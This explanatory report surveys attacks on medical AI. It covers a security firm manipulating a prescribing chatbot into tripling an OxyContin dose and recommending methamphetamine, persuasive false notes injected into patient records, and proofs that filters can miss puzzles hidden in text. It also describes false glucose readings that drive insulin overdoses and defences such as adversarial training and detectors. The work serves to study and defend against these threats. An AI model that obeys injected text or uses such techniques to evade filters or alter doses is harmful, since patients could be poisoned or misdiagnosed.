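Doctronic is a US company whose chatbot renews prescriptions in a pilot programme in Utah. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the security firm Mindgard manipulated the chatbot into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommending methamphetamine as a treatment and repeating false claims about vaccines. Mindgard typed to the chatbot directly, so it didn't need to hide anything in a document. The firm said the flaws remained after it alerted Doctronic twice in January.

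These reports do not show that anyone obtained or altered a prescription in Utah. Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot, and Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) notes that the Utah system has some safeguards that do not depend on the chatbot. Doctronic told Axios that it excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin from all its programmes, whatever appears in a conversation. If so, the most alarming example could not have led to a refill, although a false statement about an eligible drug might still get past the safeguards.

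Doctors were also still reviewing every refill order in the programme's first phase, according to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (July 2026). Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, which would remove that check. It is unclear whether the product counts as a medical device. The company's executives regard it as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell AP whether they had sought FDA permission.

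### False notes in patient records

*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) studied two systems in which several AI agents read the same patient record and agree on an answer. MDAgents assigns each case to a single agent or a team, depending on how complex the case is. In MedAgents, a group of specialist agents discusses the case until they agree.

The researchers took 591 questions from the US medical licensing examination and, at the end of each patient record, added a passage arguing for a wrong answer. They then counted how many of a system's correct answers changed to the attacker's answer. With the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the attack succeeded 29% of the time on a single model, 27% on MDAgents and 22% on MedAgents. With Llama-3.3-70B, it succeeded 52% of the time on a single model and 61% on MDAgents.

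Discussion helped little because every agent had read the same false passage. In MDAgents with Llama, most agents on a team agreed on a wrong answer for about one in five ordinary records and almost two thirds of attacked ones.

Only two of the eight kinds of passage contained an instruction to the model. The other six were written to persuade it, such as a note claiming that a team of specialists had agreed on the attacker's answer. Even with the most effective existing defence against it, this note changed MDAgents' answer in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

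Even a perfect separation of instructions from data, which some hope will solve prompt injection, would let the note through as data because it contains no command. Sakib and colleagues also tested a version of Llama that its developers had trained to follow only trusted instructions, and the success rate against MDAgents fell only from 61% to 55%.

The rest of the record often gave reason to doubt a persuasive false note. When Sakib and colleagues asked the same model separately whether the patient's findings supported the passage, it rejected 84–89% of the passages that had changed its answer. This suggests that a careful human reader could have rejected many of them too, although a clinician's judgement may differ from a model's.

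The researchers built a defence on this separate check, which reduced the success rate of attacks on the examination questions to 4–7%. The defence was less effective on *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark that hides unsafe recommendations in retrieved medical documents. The benchmark scores clinical harm separately from obedience to injected instructions, because a model that follows an injected formatting command may not endanger anyone. Across three systems, the defence reduced harmful answers from 27–33% to 12–20%.

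Every attacked record in these tests already contained the false text, so the rates do not reflect how hard it is to insert that text. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Newer models and repeated attempts

Many of the models in these experiments are now out of date, and newer ones resist injection far better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The same month, it reported that Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary from September, notes a further improvement against injections in outside content.

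According to a summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by the agency Digital Applied (2026), attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The testers allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

How reassuring this is depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

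1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.41%, the chance of at least one success is 34% in 100 attempts and 56% in 200. At a p of 2.09%, it would be 98.5% in 200 attempts. An attacker therefore needs about 169 attempts for an even chance of success against the newer model, instead of 33. That is a real improvement, but a persistent attacker could still automate that many attempts.

This calculation treats 0.41% as the success rate of a single attempt. If it were instead the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, the figure would already account for the repeated attempts, and the model would be far safer than calculated. Published rates are directly comparable only if they are all per attempt or all per scenario with the same number of attempts.

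Real attempts are rarely independent. If attacks always succeed in one of 244 scenarios and never in the other 243, the average success rate is still 0.41%, but an attacker stuck with one of the 243 safe scenarios will never succeed. Dependence can also help the attacker, who may learn from each failure and improve the next attempt.

In medicine, the number of attempts an attacker gets varies a lot. A patient who wants a particular drug can restart a chatbot conversation repeatedly. Someone who sends a referral letter usually gets one try and never sees the draft report, though they could practice on a public version of the same model if they knew which one it was. David C points out that attackers probably have to refine their methods, so logging failed attempts may reveal an attack early.

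An attacker who doesn't care which patient is harmed can also make one attempt on each of many records. Altering 10,000 records at a success rate of 0.41% would produce about 41 wrong results on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

Low rates of successful injection in coding may not carry over to medicine either. An injection that makes a coding agent run a forbidden command leaves clear evidence, but an injected false clinical opinion looks like the text a medical model is supposed to use. Attacks on a medical model could also arrive in outside content, such as a referral letter. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed directly into the chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content.

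The results developers publish are measurements, and a low measurement is not a guarantee. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card makes this point about alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it applies equally to prompt injection tests.

### Why a cheap filter cannot be guaranteed to work

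A maker might put a smaller program in front of the model to screen out malicious text. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no such filter can protect every possible model if the filter uses much less computation than the model. They published a revised version as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

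The proof uses a **time-lock puzzle**, which hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. In one version, the solver squares a number many times and finds the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. For example, n could be 77, and the solver could start with 2 and square it ten times, which raises 2 to the power 2^10 = 1,024. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another. Whoever set the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so they can replace the exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use much larger primes and far more squarings.

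The attacker then hides the puzzle in harmless text. A language model uses random digits to choose among likely words. If "cough" and "fever" are equally likely to come next, a 0 might select "cough" and a 1 "fever". The attacker replaces the random digits with the digits of the puzzle and an encrypted instruction, which also look random. The resulting prompt reads like a harmless one. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one.

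The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. The revised version also assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe that both exist, but nobody has proved it for either. The proof also requires many different innocent prompts for the attacker to imitate. Under the speed condition in lecture notes from MIT (2026), if the model runs for time t, the filter can run for only t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the filter gets a thousand steps when the model takes a million.

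The researchers also proved versions of this result under other conditions. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter with much more computing time fails, but this requires a model that cooperates with the attacker. Filters that check the model's answers can also fail, even if they run for longer than the model, if recognising the harm takes even longer.

The theorem's main limitation for medical devices is that it only proves such a model exists. Ball and colleagues designed a model that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them, and they accept that this behaviour may seem contrived. Drafting radiology reports does not require it. The theorem therefore shows that nobody can guarantee a filter that uses less computation than the model if they can't examine the model's internal workings, but not that a hospital's filter will miss a hidden sentence in a referral letter.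 A maker could also use a filter as powerful as the model, which this theorem about incoming text does not cover.

In May 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a second proof, which shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. It holds even if the filter uses a lot of computation. The proof extends the reasoning that Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show that no finite set of axioms can settle every mathematical question. A guardrail that blocked all prompts would be an exception, so the result matters for systems that still accept a useful range of language. For those systems, it comes closer than the theorems about image classifiers to showing that no fixed defence can be complete.

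The proof does not give attackers a method for finding a prompt that gets through the guardrails, and the search may take a great deal of effort. Vassilev recommends making the search even harder by constantly looking for new attacks and updating the guardrails, and planning to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Constant updating may be harder for a medical device than for a chatbot, because few devices have an FDA-authorized plan for future model changes.

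## Devices that must act on the data they receive

Premise 1, that a device must respond to data its maker does not control, is close to true by definition. But devices differ a lot in how freely they can reject a particular reading, and some can hardly do so at all. An insulin pump that rejects a suspicious glucose reading may leave its wearer untreated, whereas a chatbot user usually loses only a little time when the chatbot refuses a suspicious prompt.

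### When a device can stop and ask

Software that reads mammograms alongside a radiologist can reject an image with little harm, because the radiologist still reads it and a technologist can repeat a poor exposure. The maker can therefore set the software to reject every file that looks slightly odd.

A heart monitor can't safely discard every trace that looks faulty. During ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the trace becomes an irregular scribble that can look much like the signal from a loose electrode. If the monitor ignored such traces, it would stay silent during a cardiac arrest, but if it sounded an alarm for every one, it would soon exhaust the staff. Attackers can aim for either outcome. *DSTAN-Med* (2026), which proposes a way to detect false data from bedside monitors, considers attackers who hide a real emergency by keeping readings below the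 alarm threshold, and others who cause so many false alarms that staff stop trusting the monitor.

Too much insulin can kill in hours and too little in days (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024, *GlucOS*). Once a pump has delivered insulin, nobody can remove it from the body. Stopping the pump isn't always safe either, because someone with high glucose and little active insulin needs more insulin.

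Unusual readings are also common in people who are ill. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) applied two standard outlier tests to unaltered data from 12 people with type 1 diabetes. On average, one test flagged 12% of a person's measurements and the other flagged 3%. The first test flagged 37% of one intensive care patient's measurements. The researchers stress that such values may be genuine and medically important. If a closed-loop device took a reading every five minutes and asked its wearer to confirm 3% to 12% of its readings, it would ask 9 to 34 times a day, including at night.

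A better check, used in the experimental insulin system GlucOS, compares each reading with what a model of the body predicts. Over 90 days, one user's glucose did not match the prediction 9% of the time, including 49 stretches of half an hour or more. Venugopalan and colleagues reviewed one week with the user and found that exercise had caused all five of that week's long stretches. GlucOS hands control back to the user only after a mismatch has lasted two hours, and none lasted that long. The delay prevents needless shutdowns, but it would also give an attacker more time.

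A rough calculation shows how strong the case for acting on a reading can be. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, gave each kind of wrong prediction a weight for its severity. Predicting high glucose when it is normal has a weight of 32, and predicting normal glucose when it is high has a weight of 4. Let p be the probability that a high reading is false and the patient's glucose is really normal. The expected harm is 32p if the device acts on the reading and 4(1 − p) if it treats the patient as normal. Ignoring the reading is better only if

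p > 4 / (32 + 4) ≈ 11%.

The researchers chose the weights without help from diabetes specialists, so 11% is not a clinical threshold. But the calculation shows that even when a mistaken dose is eight times as harmful as a missed one, a device should usually act on a high reading unless false readings are common or there is a specific reason to doubt the reading.

### One false reading and the dose it produces

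Suppose a person's glucose is 110 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), which is normal, and someone changes the reading to 300 on its way to a dosing app. The app aims for 110 and assumes that one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50. Ignoring any insulin already active in the body, it advises

(300 − 110) / 50 = 3.8 units.

That is enough insulin for a drop of 190, but the person's glucose is only 110. A dose of 0.8 units would bring it down to 70, and anything below that is considered hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose. These numbers are illustrative. A real body would release some stored glucose in response, and the person could eat something on noticing symptoms. However, injected insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to peak (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*), so the person could feel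 well for some time after an overdose.

A range check would accept the false reading because glucose does reach 300 in people with diabetes. A check on how fast glucose changes would catch a jump from 110 to 300 in five minutes, but an attacker could raise the value gradually. If the check allowed a rise of up to 15 between readings, the false value could reach 300 in just over an hour.

### An attack between the sensor and the app

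*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack of this kind on a blood glucose management system. A model in the cloud predicts the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead from the sensor's readings, and an app on the patient's phone uses the prediction to recommend an insulin dose.

The attacker in this study exploits known flaws in Bluetooth to intercept and change the sensor's readings on their way to the phone. The attacker cannot change what the patient types in, such as meals and finger-prick results, but can read it on a compromised phone and choose false readings that fit. A data leak from the phone becomes serious when the sensor link also lets an attacker alter readings. Analysts who assessed each component alone might treat the leak as a minor problem.

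The researchers tested their attack on a published neural network for predicting glucose, using recorded data from six people with type 1 diabetes, rather than on a commercial product or a living patient. They had in mind Dreamed Advisor Pro, an FDA-authorized app, but its algorithm is confidential. They used a general-purpose program for black-box attacks to search for false sensor readings that would make the network predict high glucose.

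To keep the false readings physiologically plausible, the researchers restricted them to between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient, and between 180 and 499 mg/dL for a patient who had eaten two hours earlier. They count glucose above these lower limits as high, and 499 is the highest value in the data. The table shows how often the attack made the network predict high glucose, from the least to the most vulnerable patient.

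| True state | Fasting | After a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal glucose | 67% to 100% | 44% to 98% |
| Low glucose | 72% to 100% | 28% to 100% |

In 2025, Elnawawy and colleagues repeated the attack on six more people and again found large differences between patients. Two of the three people hardest to attack had the highest proportions of normal readings in their ordinary data. This may mean people with the least stable glucose are easiest to attack, but 12 people are too few to be sure.

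The percentages don't measure how often an attack would cause a dangerous overdose. The researchers counted a prediction of 126 for a fasting patient as a success, as they did a prediction of 400, even though 126 would hardly change the dose. They also did not calculate the resulting doses or simulate their effects on the patient. In the version of the system that the researchers described in 2025, the patient has to approve each dose before the pump delivers it. An alert patient who hadn't eaten might question a high reading, but this check is weaker when the patient is in a hurry or the false reading seems reasonable. Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on a blood glucose management system when they published the case study.

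### Fifteen devices and the equipment around them

Connected equipment can also expose devices for conditions other than diabetes to attack. Mitra and colleagues report that 11 of the 15 AI-enabled devices they examined were vulnerable to false data injection, in which an attacker inserts false data into the data on its way to the model. For each device, they looked for published attacks on its type of model and for known security flaws in the equipment and connections it relies on.

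They did not try to attack the devices, and for about half of them they had to guess what type of model the maker used. Their count therefore shows that plausible attack routes are common, but not that an attack would succeed on any particular product. IDx-DR, for example, looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It uses a camera that comes with a computer running Windows 7, an old operating system with known vulnerabilities. An attacker who gained control of that computer could alter the photographs before IDx-DR received them, no matter how well its maker had secured the software.

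Mitra and colleagues also list the worst likely result of an error in each device. For MammoScreen, which detects breast cancer, that result is a wrong diagnosis. For the insulin-dosing app d-Nav and the heart-rhythm software CardioLogs, it is wrong treatment that could be fatal. They rate errors in nine of the 15 devices as potentially fatal.

In the 2024 study, Elnawawy and colleagues classed an error as potentially fatal if the device was for emergencies and a medical expert would not have time to check the result. This test is useful because it also identifies devices that cannot safely wait for a person to check. But the published ratings don't follow it consistently. Both papers rate errors in Paige Prostate, which analyses tissue slides for cancer, as potentially fatal, although a pathologist normally has time to look at the slide again. A missed breast cancer can also kill, but radiologists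 have similar time to check a mammogram. The time available for checking is therefore a better guide than the rating to how much a device depends on each input.

Makers are also giving up some control. Mitra and colleagues list seven closed-loop insulin systems, five of which include components that the FDA has designated as interoperable, meaning they can work with other companies' products. Patients get more choice of sensors and pumps, but the company that writes the dosing software may have no say in how another company secures its sensor.

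### Would a simple formula be fooled too?

One objection is that these attacks have little to do with AI. The advice to inject 3.8 units came from a subtraction and a division, and a nurse who trusted the same reading might give a similar dose. On this view, the false reading of 300 is a forged input, not an adversarial one.

The objection is largely right, and it also applies to the 2024 experiment. Every false reading there was in the high range, so a doctor who saw only those readings would probably also have concluded that the patient had high glucose. For one patient with normal glucose after a meal, the attack on the network succeeded only 44% of the time, whereas a formula that used a single altered reading would have classified it as high every time. A model that uses a patient's recent history can therefore be harder to mislead with an obviously false value than a simple formula.

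A trained model adds the risk that some inputs can lead it to choose a dangerous dose when a formula or a clinician would choose a safe one from the same numbers. With the simple formula, an engineer can calculate the effect of any false reading in advance. An error of 10 mg/dL changes the dose by 0.2 units, so an attacker would have to misstate the glucose by 50 mg/dL to add a full unit.

Forecasting can make a device more sensitive to false readings even without machine learning. The Tandem Mobi pump predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts insulin accordingly, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared as World’s First and Only Tubeless AID*. A much cruder device might draw a straight line through the last two readings, taken five minutes apart, and dose for the value 30 minutes ahead. If the patient's glucose is steady and an attacker raises only the latest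 reading by 10, the forecast is 70 too high and the dose is 1.4 units too large, seven times the error without forecasting. An engineer can see this factor of seven in the formula, and it is the same for every patient. But a neural network's sensitivity varies from one input to another, so a few combinations of readings may have a much larger effect than any the maker has tested.

In *ReLUSyn*, Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) looked for such combinations in an experimental insulin controller. A small neural network calculated the next dose from 37 glucose readings and 37 insulin amounts, covering about three hours. Two other networks set the lowest and highest doses the system would accept. They assumed an attacker who knew all the parameters and wanted to produce a dose just below the upper limit by changing as few inputs as possible, and by as little as possible.

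Researchers translated the network into a set of linear equations and inequalities, which an optimisation program can solve exactly, and found about 7,000 successful attacks in less than a second. Small changes to two randomly chosen inputs did not reliably work. The changes found by the program are much closer to adversarial inputs than the false value of 300 is, because they leave most of the patient's record true. The doses stayed within the system's limits, so the harm depends on how tight those limits are and how often the attacker can repeat the attack.

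A maker could use the same method to try to rule out a specified kind of attack. If the optimisation program shows that the equations have no solution, no such attack exists. This is practical for a network with 74 inputs and two layers of 50 units, but much harder for one that reads million-pixel scans. The result would cover only the changes the maker specified and would not protect against forged readings.

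Adding a second network as a safety monitor can also introduce new errors. In *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), a tiny change to the input switched a monitor's output from "unsafe" with 93% confidence to "safe" with more than 99.9% confidence.

### Closed-loop insulin systems under attack

Venugopalan and colleagues simulated the worst that a trained model could do in a closed-loop insulin system. In 21 virtual patients, a properly working neural network kept glucose in the healthy range 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced it with a malicious version that gave ten times the dose, the patients were hypoglycaemic throughout. When a simple formula limited the extra insulin this version could deliver, glucose was in range 78% of the time.

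This protection works against a bad model but not against false readings. The researchers assumed that nobody tampers with the glucose sensor, and the formula that limits the dose uses the same sensor as the network. A false reading of 300 would therefore raise both the dose and the limit.

Venugopalan and colleagues also describe an attack that requires no false data. Someone who prepares a patient's food, for example at a restaurant, could choose the amount of carbohydrate so that the resulting glucose readings lead the model to a wrong dose. Authenticating the sensor would not help because every reading would be true. The researchers did not test this attack, and an attacker would need to know a lot about the model and the patient's metabolism.

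*KnowSafe* (2023), a study of simulated closed-loop insulin delivery, provides the strongest evidence that attacks on these systems may be hard to carry out. The researchers added a detector that keeps a running total of the differences between the sensor's readings and a model's predictions. An attack that changed the readings as much as possible could last only a few dosing cycles before being detected. An attack that made small changes over a long period escaped detection but did not alter insulin delivery enough to endanger the patient.

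This challenges the idea that plausible false data are enough to cause harm. Glucose changes slowly, which gives a detector many chances to pick up a discrepancy, and a small error in a reading normally causes only a small error in the dose. However, the two attacks were simple and did not target the weak points of a trained controller. The attack by Kashyap and colleagues did, but it was not tested against this kind of detector. A more demanding test would use a targeted attack on a trained controller, with a detector running and a simulated patient responding to each dose.

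Neural-network insulin controllers have been tested in small patient trials. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, describes one that Pryor and colleagues tested for a week in six adults. The network imitates a conventional control algorithm, and 99% of its small automatic doses differed from the algorithm's by less than 0.032 units. This is reassuring about ordinary use but is much weaker evidence of safety under attack, because two controllers can agree on nearly all normal readings and still respond very differently to readings an attacker has chosen to make them disagree.

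Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report another pilot trial, in which a neural network used a sixth of the computation of a conventional algorithm and kept patients in the healthy range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the conventional algorithm. They suggest that machine learning may at first reduce the computation that proven methods need, rather than replace them. A maker would have to decide whether the reduced computation justifies a controller whose behaviour is harder to check.

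The MiniMed Fit, a closed-loop pump, can deliver correction doses every five minutes, according to MiniMed (2026). The FDA cleared it in November 2026, and the company expects to launch it in the United States in spring 2027. Mitra and colleagues found that the pumps on the market in 2025 did not use machine learning, so the danger to their users came only from false data. This may not be true of every newer product, since companies keep replacing their algorithms. For example, the FDA cleared a new one in December 2026, according to RTTNews' *Beta Bionics' 3D Intelligence Algorithm Wins FDA Clearance* (2026).

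d-Nav uses a trained model, but the patient still decides whether to inject. If a trained model controlled a closed-loop pump, an adversarial input could change the dose and the patient would have no chance to refuse it.

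## Defences built into the model

Premise 4 is that no available measure blocks every adversarial input while keeping the device useful. A maker could try to refute it by training the model to withstand altered data, by proving that small changes to the data cannot affect the model's results, or by adding a detector that rejects altered data. Researchers have tried all three repeatedly. These defences have made attacks harder, but attackers who know which defence they face have usually found a way past it.

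### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training has the best record of any defence without a proof. The developer first alters each training example in whatever allowed way increases the model's error most, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered version instead of the original. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

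min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is a training image, y its correct label, δ the change and S the set of allowed changes. f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and L measures its error. The attacker picks δ to maximise the error, and the developer picks θ to minimise the average of that worst error.

The inner maximum is easy to find for the two-measurement model. The patient with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.5 has z = 0.6 and a score of 0.65. A common measure of error is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the right answer, which is 0.44 for this patient. An attacker who may shift each measurement by 0.35 can lower z to −0.1, which raises the error to 0.74, the inner maximum. Adversarial training is designed to reduce this larger error instead of the 0.44 used in ordinary training, so moving the decision boundary away from this patient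 reduces the error more in adversarial training.

For a deep network, developers can only approximate the maximum, typically by taking ten steps along the gradient. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each round of training takes about nine times the usual computation. The result comes with no guarantee, because a better attack may find changes that the ten steps missed, and the training does not cover changes outside S.

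RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with a standard set of four attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
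| Best model on the leaderboard, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Robust and ordinary networks combined, 2024 | 95.23% | 68.06% |

Despite this progress, the best model still gets more than a quarter of the attacked images wrong. On a similar collection with 100 classes, the top model on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.22% of ordinary images but only 42.66% of attacked ones.

Bartoldson and colleagues built the 73.71% model using 300 million synthetic training images. They also trained many smaller models to estimate how robustness grows with computing power, and they predict it will level off near 90%. Matching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

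In a small study, people also labelled only 90% of the attacked images correctly. The attack had changed the other 10% so much that the original label no longer fitted, such as a horse that no longer looked like one to people. Such an image is not an adversarial input, because a competent reader would get it wrong too. The leaderboard still counts it as the model's mistake, so its scores somewhat understate how robust the best models are.

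### The price in ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) argues that comparisons like the one in the table hide most of the accuracy that robust models lose, because much better ordinary models exist. The best robust model in the table appears to lose only about one percentage point of ordinary accuracy. But the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10, and the robust model makes more than twelve times as many errors as that model does on unattacked images.

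Some of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary models of the same design, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate, depending on the test. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024, so later methods may do better. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one, as in the last row of the table, recovers some of the lost accuracy but lowers accuracy under attack by a few points.

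In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) measured the same trade-off on five collections of medical images, including CT scans, chest X-rays and tissue slides. Under attack, the ordinary models were right at most 0.04% of the time, while the adversarially trained ones were right 57% to 74% of the time. Adversarial training lowered accuracy without an attack by 2 to 12 points. This accuracy fell from 89% to 76% on tissue slides and from 83% to 73% on retinal scans.

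The researchers also repeated the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new model learns only from fragile patterns. The model reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing. Fragile patterns therefore help classify medical images too.

A rough calculation shows when the trade is worthwhile. In the most favourable case, adversarial training prevents 74 errors in every 100 attacked images and causes 2 in every 100 others. It then reduces the total number of errors if attackers alter more than

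2 / (2 + 74) ≈ 3%

of all images. In the least favourable case, with 57 errors prevented and 12 caused, the figure is 17%. This treats all errors as equally harmful, and a maker might reasonably give more weight to an error that an attacker has chosen. Hasan and colleagues describe the choice as an ethical dilemma between defending against theoretical threats and giving actual patients the most accurate diagnosis.

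Adversarial training may also help when nobody attacks. Mouton and colleagues tested their models on images degraded by blur, noise, compression and similar faults. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised accuracy on these images from 25% to 46% for tissue slides and from 28% to 61% for retinal scans. Pneumonia X-rays were the only images for which it did not help. However, the ordinary models had no special training for such faults, and a manufacturer could train a model to handle them without using adversarial training.

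The images in this study were only 32 by 32 pixels. A diagnostic X-ray has about a thousand times as many pixels, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks become easier as resolution rises. A real device may therefore be less accurate under attack than the 57% to 74% measured in the study.

### A guarantee within a small radius

Certified robustness provides a proof that a model's result cannot change within a stated size of perturbation around a given input, which adversarial training does not. Randomised smoothing is one method of certification that works even for large networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved an exact guarantee for it in 2019.

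The device makes many copies of a scan, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on every copy and reports the majority result. A small change to the original scan hardly affects the collection of noisy copies, so it cannot shift many votes. For a device with two possible results, the majority cannot change within a distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, and p is the probability that a noisy copy gives the winning result. Φ⁻¹ converts p to a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, which is 0 for 50% and 2.33 for 99%. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

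The factor of 2.33 also appears in the relation that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to a model's nearest error. For the majority vote, the same relation gives a proven minimum distance, because no boundary shape lets an attacker flip the majority with a smaller change to the input than a flat boundary does.

If σ is 0.25 and p is 99%, the certified radius is 0.58. In a scan of a million pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, the guarantee then covers changing every pixel by up to 0.00058, about a seventh of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. It also covers changing about 22,000 pixels, or 2% of the image, by one step each. It does not cover turning a single black pixel white, which is a distance of 1.

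More votes help only a little. If all 1,000 noisy copies give the same result, the maker can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is still only 0.95, and the device has to run the model 100,000 times for one scan. Stronger noise increases the radius in proportion, but it also obscures detail. Noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range could easily hide a faint lung nodule.

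Other methods can certify predictions against larger changes, but with a large loss of accuracy. RobustBench includes a small network from 2020 that is provably right on 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 images, however an attacker changes each pixel by up to 8/255. The network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

A certificate also shows only that a result is stable. If the model misses a tumour on every noisy copy of a scan, the device will report a healthy scan with a large certified radius. The certificate covers only changes that are small by the chosen measure of distance. The surgical ink and scale bars in the skin studies changed many pixels by large amounts, and rotating a scan by a few degrees would do the same. There is no obvious way to measure the size of the change when someone hides a sentence in a referral letter.

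Certificates are more useful for devices with few inputs. Suppose a device classifies a patient's glucose as high or normal from a day's 288 readings, with noise of standard deviation 10 mg/dL added to each reading. With p at 99%, the radius is 23 mg/dL, so no attacker could change the result by altering one reading by 20 mg/dL. But the certificate would not cover a reading changed from 110 to 300 mg/dL.

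### Detectors for attacked scans

A detector only has to recognise that a scan has been tampered with, which seems easier than diagnosing an attacked scan correctly, and early results on medical images were very good. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma and colleagues tested detectors on eye, chest and skin images. The detectors examined the classifier's features, which are the numbers it computes internally to produce its score. The best type of detector had an AUC above 99% against each of four standard attacks. On ordinary photographs, similar detectors often scored below 80% against some of these attacks.

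Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, explain why attacked medical images stand out. A classifier with two possible results computes its score from a weighted sum of its last set of features. The researchers proved that the gradient pushes each feature in the same direction at every step of a standard attack, because that direction depends only on the fixed weights. The features end up far outside the range of normal scans.

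Adversarial changes also shift the network's features more for medical images than for photographs. In one layer, changing each pixel by at most about one brightness step raised the average feature value by 1.67 for eye images and 0.07 for photographs.

The same sensitivity helps an attacker who knows about the detector, because features that move easily can also be moved to where the detector treats them as normal. Yao and colleagues recorded where the features of normal scans usually lie, then designed an attack that changes the diagnosis while keeping the features in that region. On eye images, one detector's AUC fell from 99.4% to 73.4%, and another's fell from 100% to 4.2%. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, so the second detector now nearly always rated an attacked image as more normal than an unaltered one. A defender could flag scans that look too normal, but the attacker could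 then aim for a more typical value.

Yao, He and colleagues (2023) extended the attack to three-dimensional scans in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* and found them even more vulnerable than two-dimensional images.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to distrust claims of near-perfect detection. The argument draws on error-correcting codes. Suppose a computer sends each binary digit three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because changing one valid message into the other takes three flips. It can also correct one flipped digit by choosing the nearer valid message. In general, a code that detects a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

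Tramèr proved the same for adversarial inputs. Suppose a detector is reliable up to a distance ε. It classifies the original scan correctly, and for every altered version within ε it either gives the right result or rejects the scan. One can then build a classifier that gets every altered version within ε/2 right:

1. Run the detector on the altered scan, and use its result if it does not reject the scan.
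2. Otherwise, search all images within ε/2 of the altered scan for one that the detector accepts, and use the result for that image.

The search always succeeds because the original scan is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's result for it is right.

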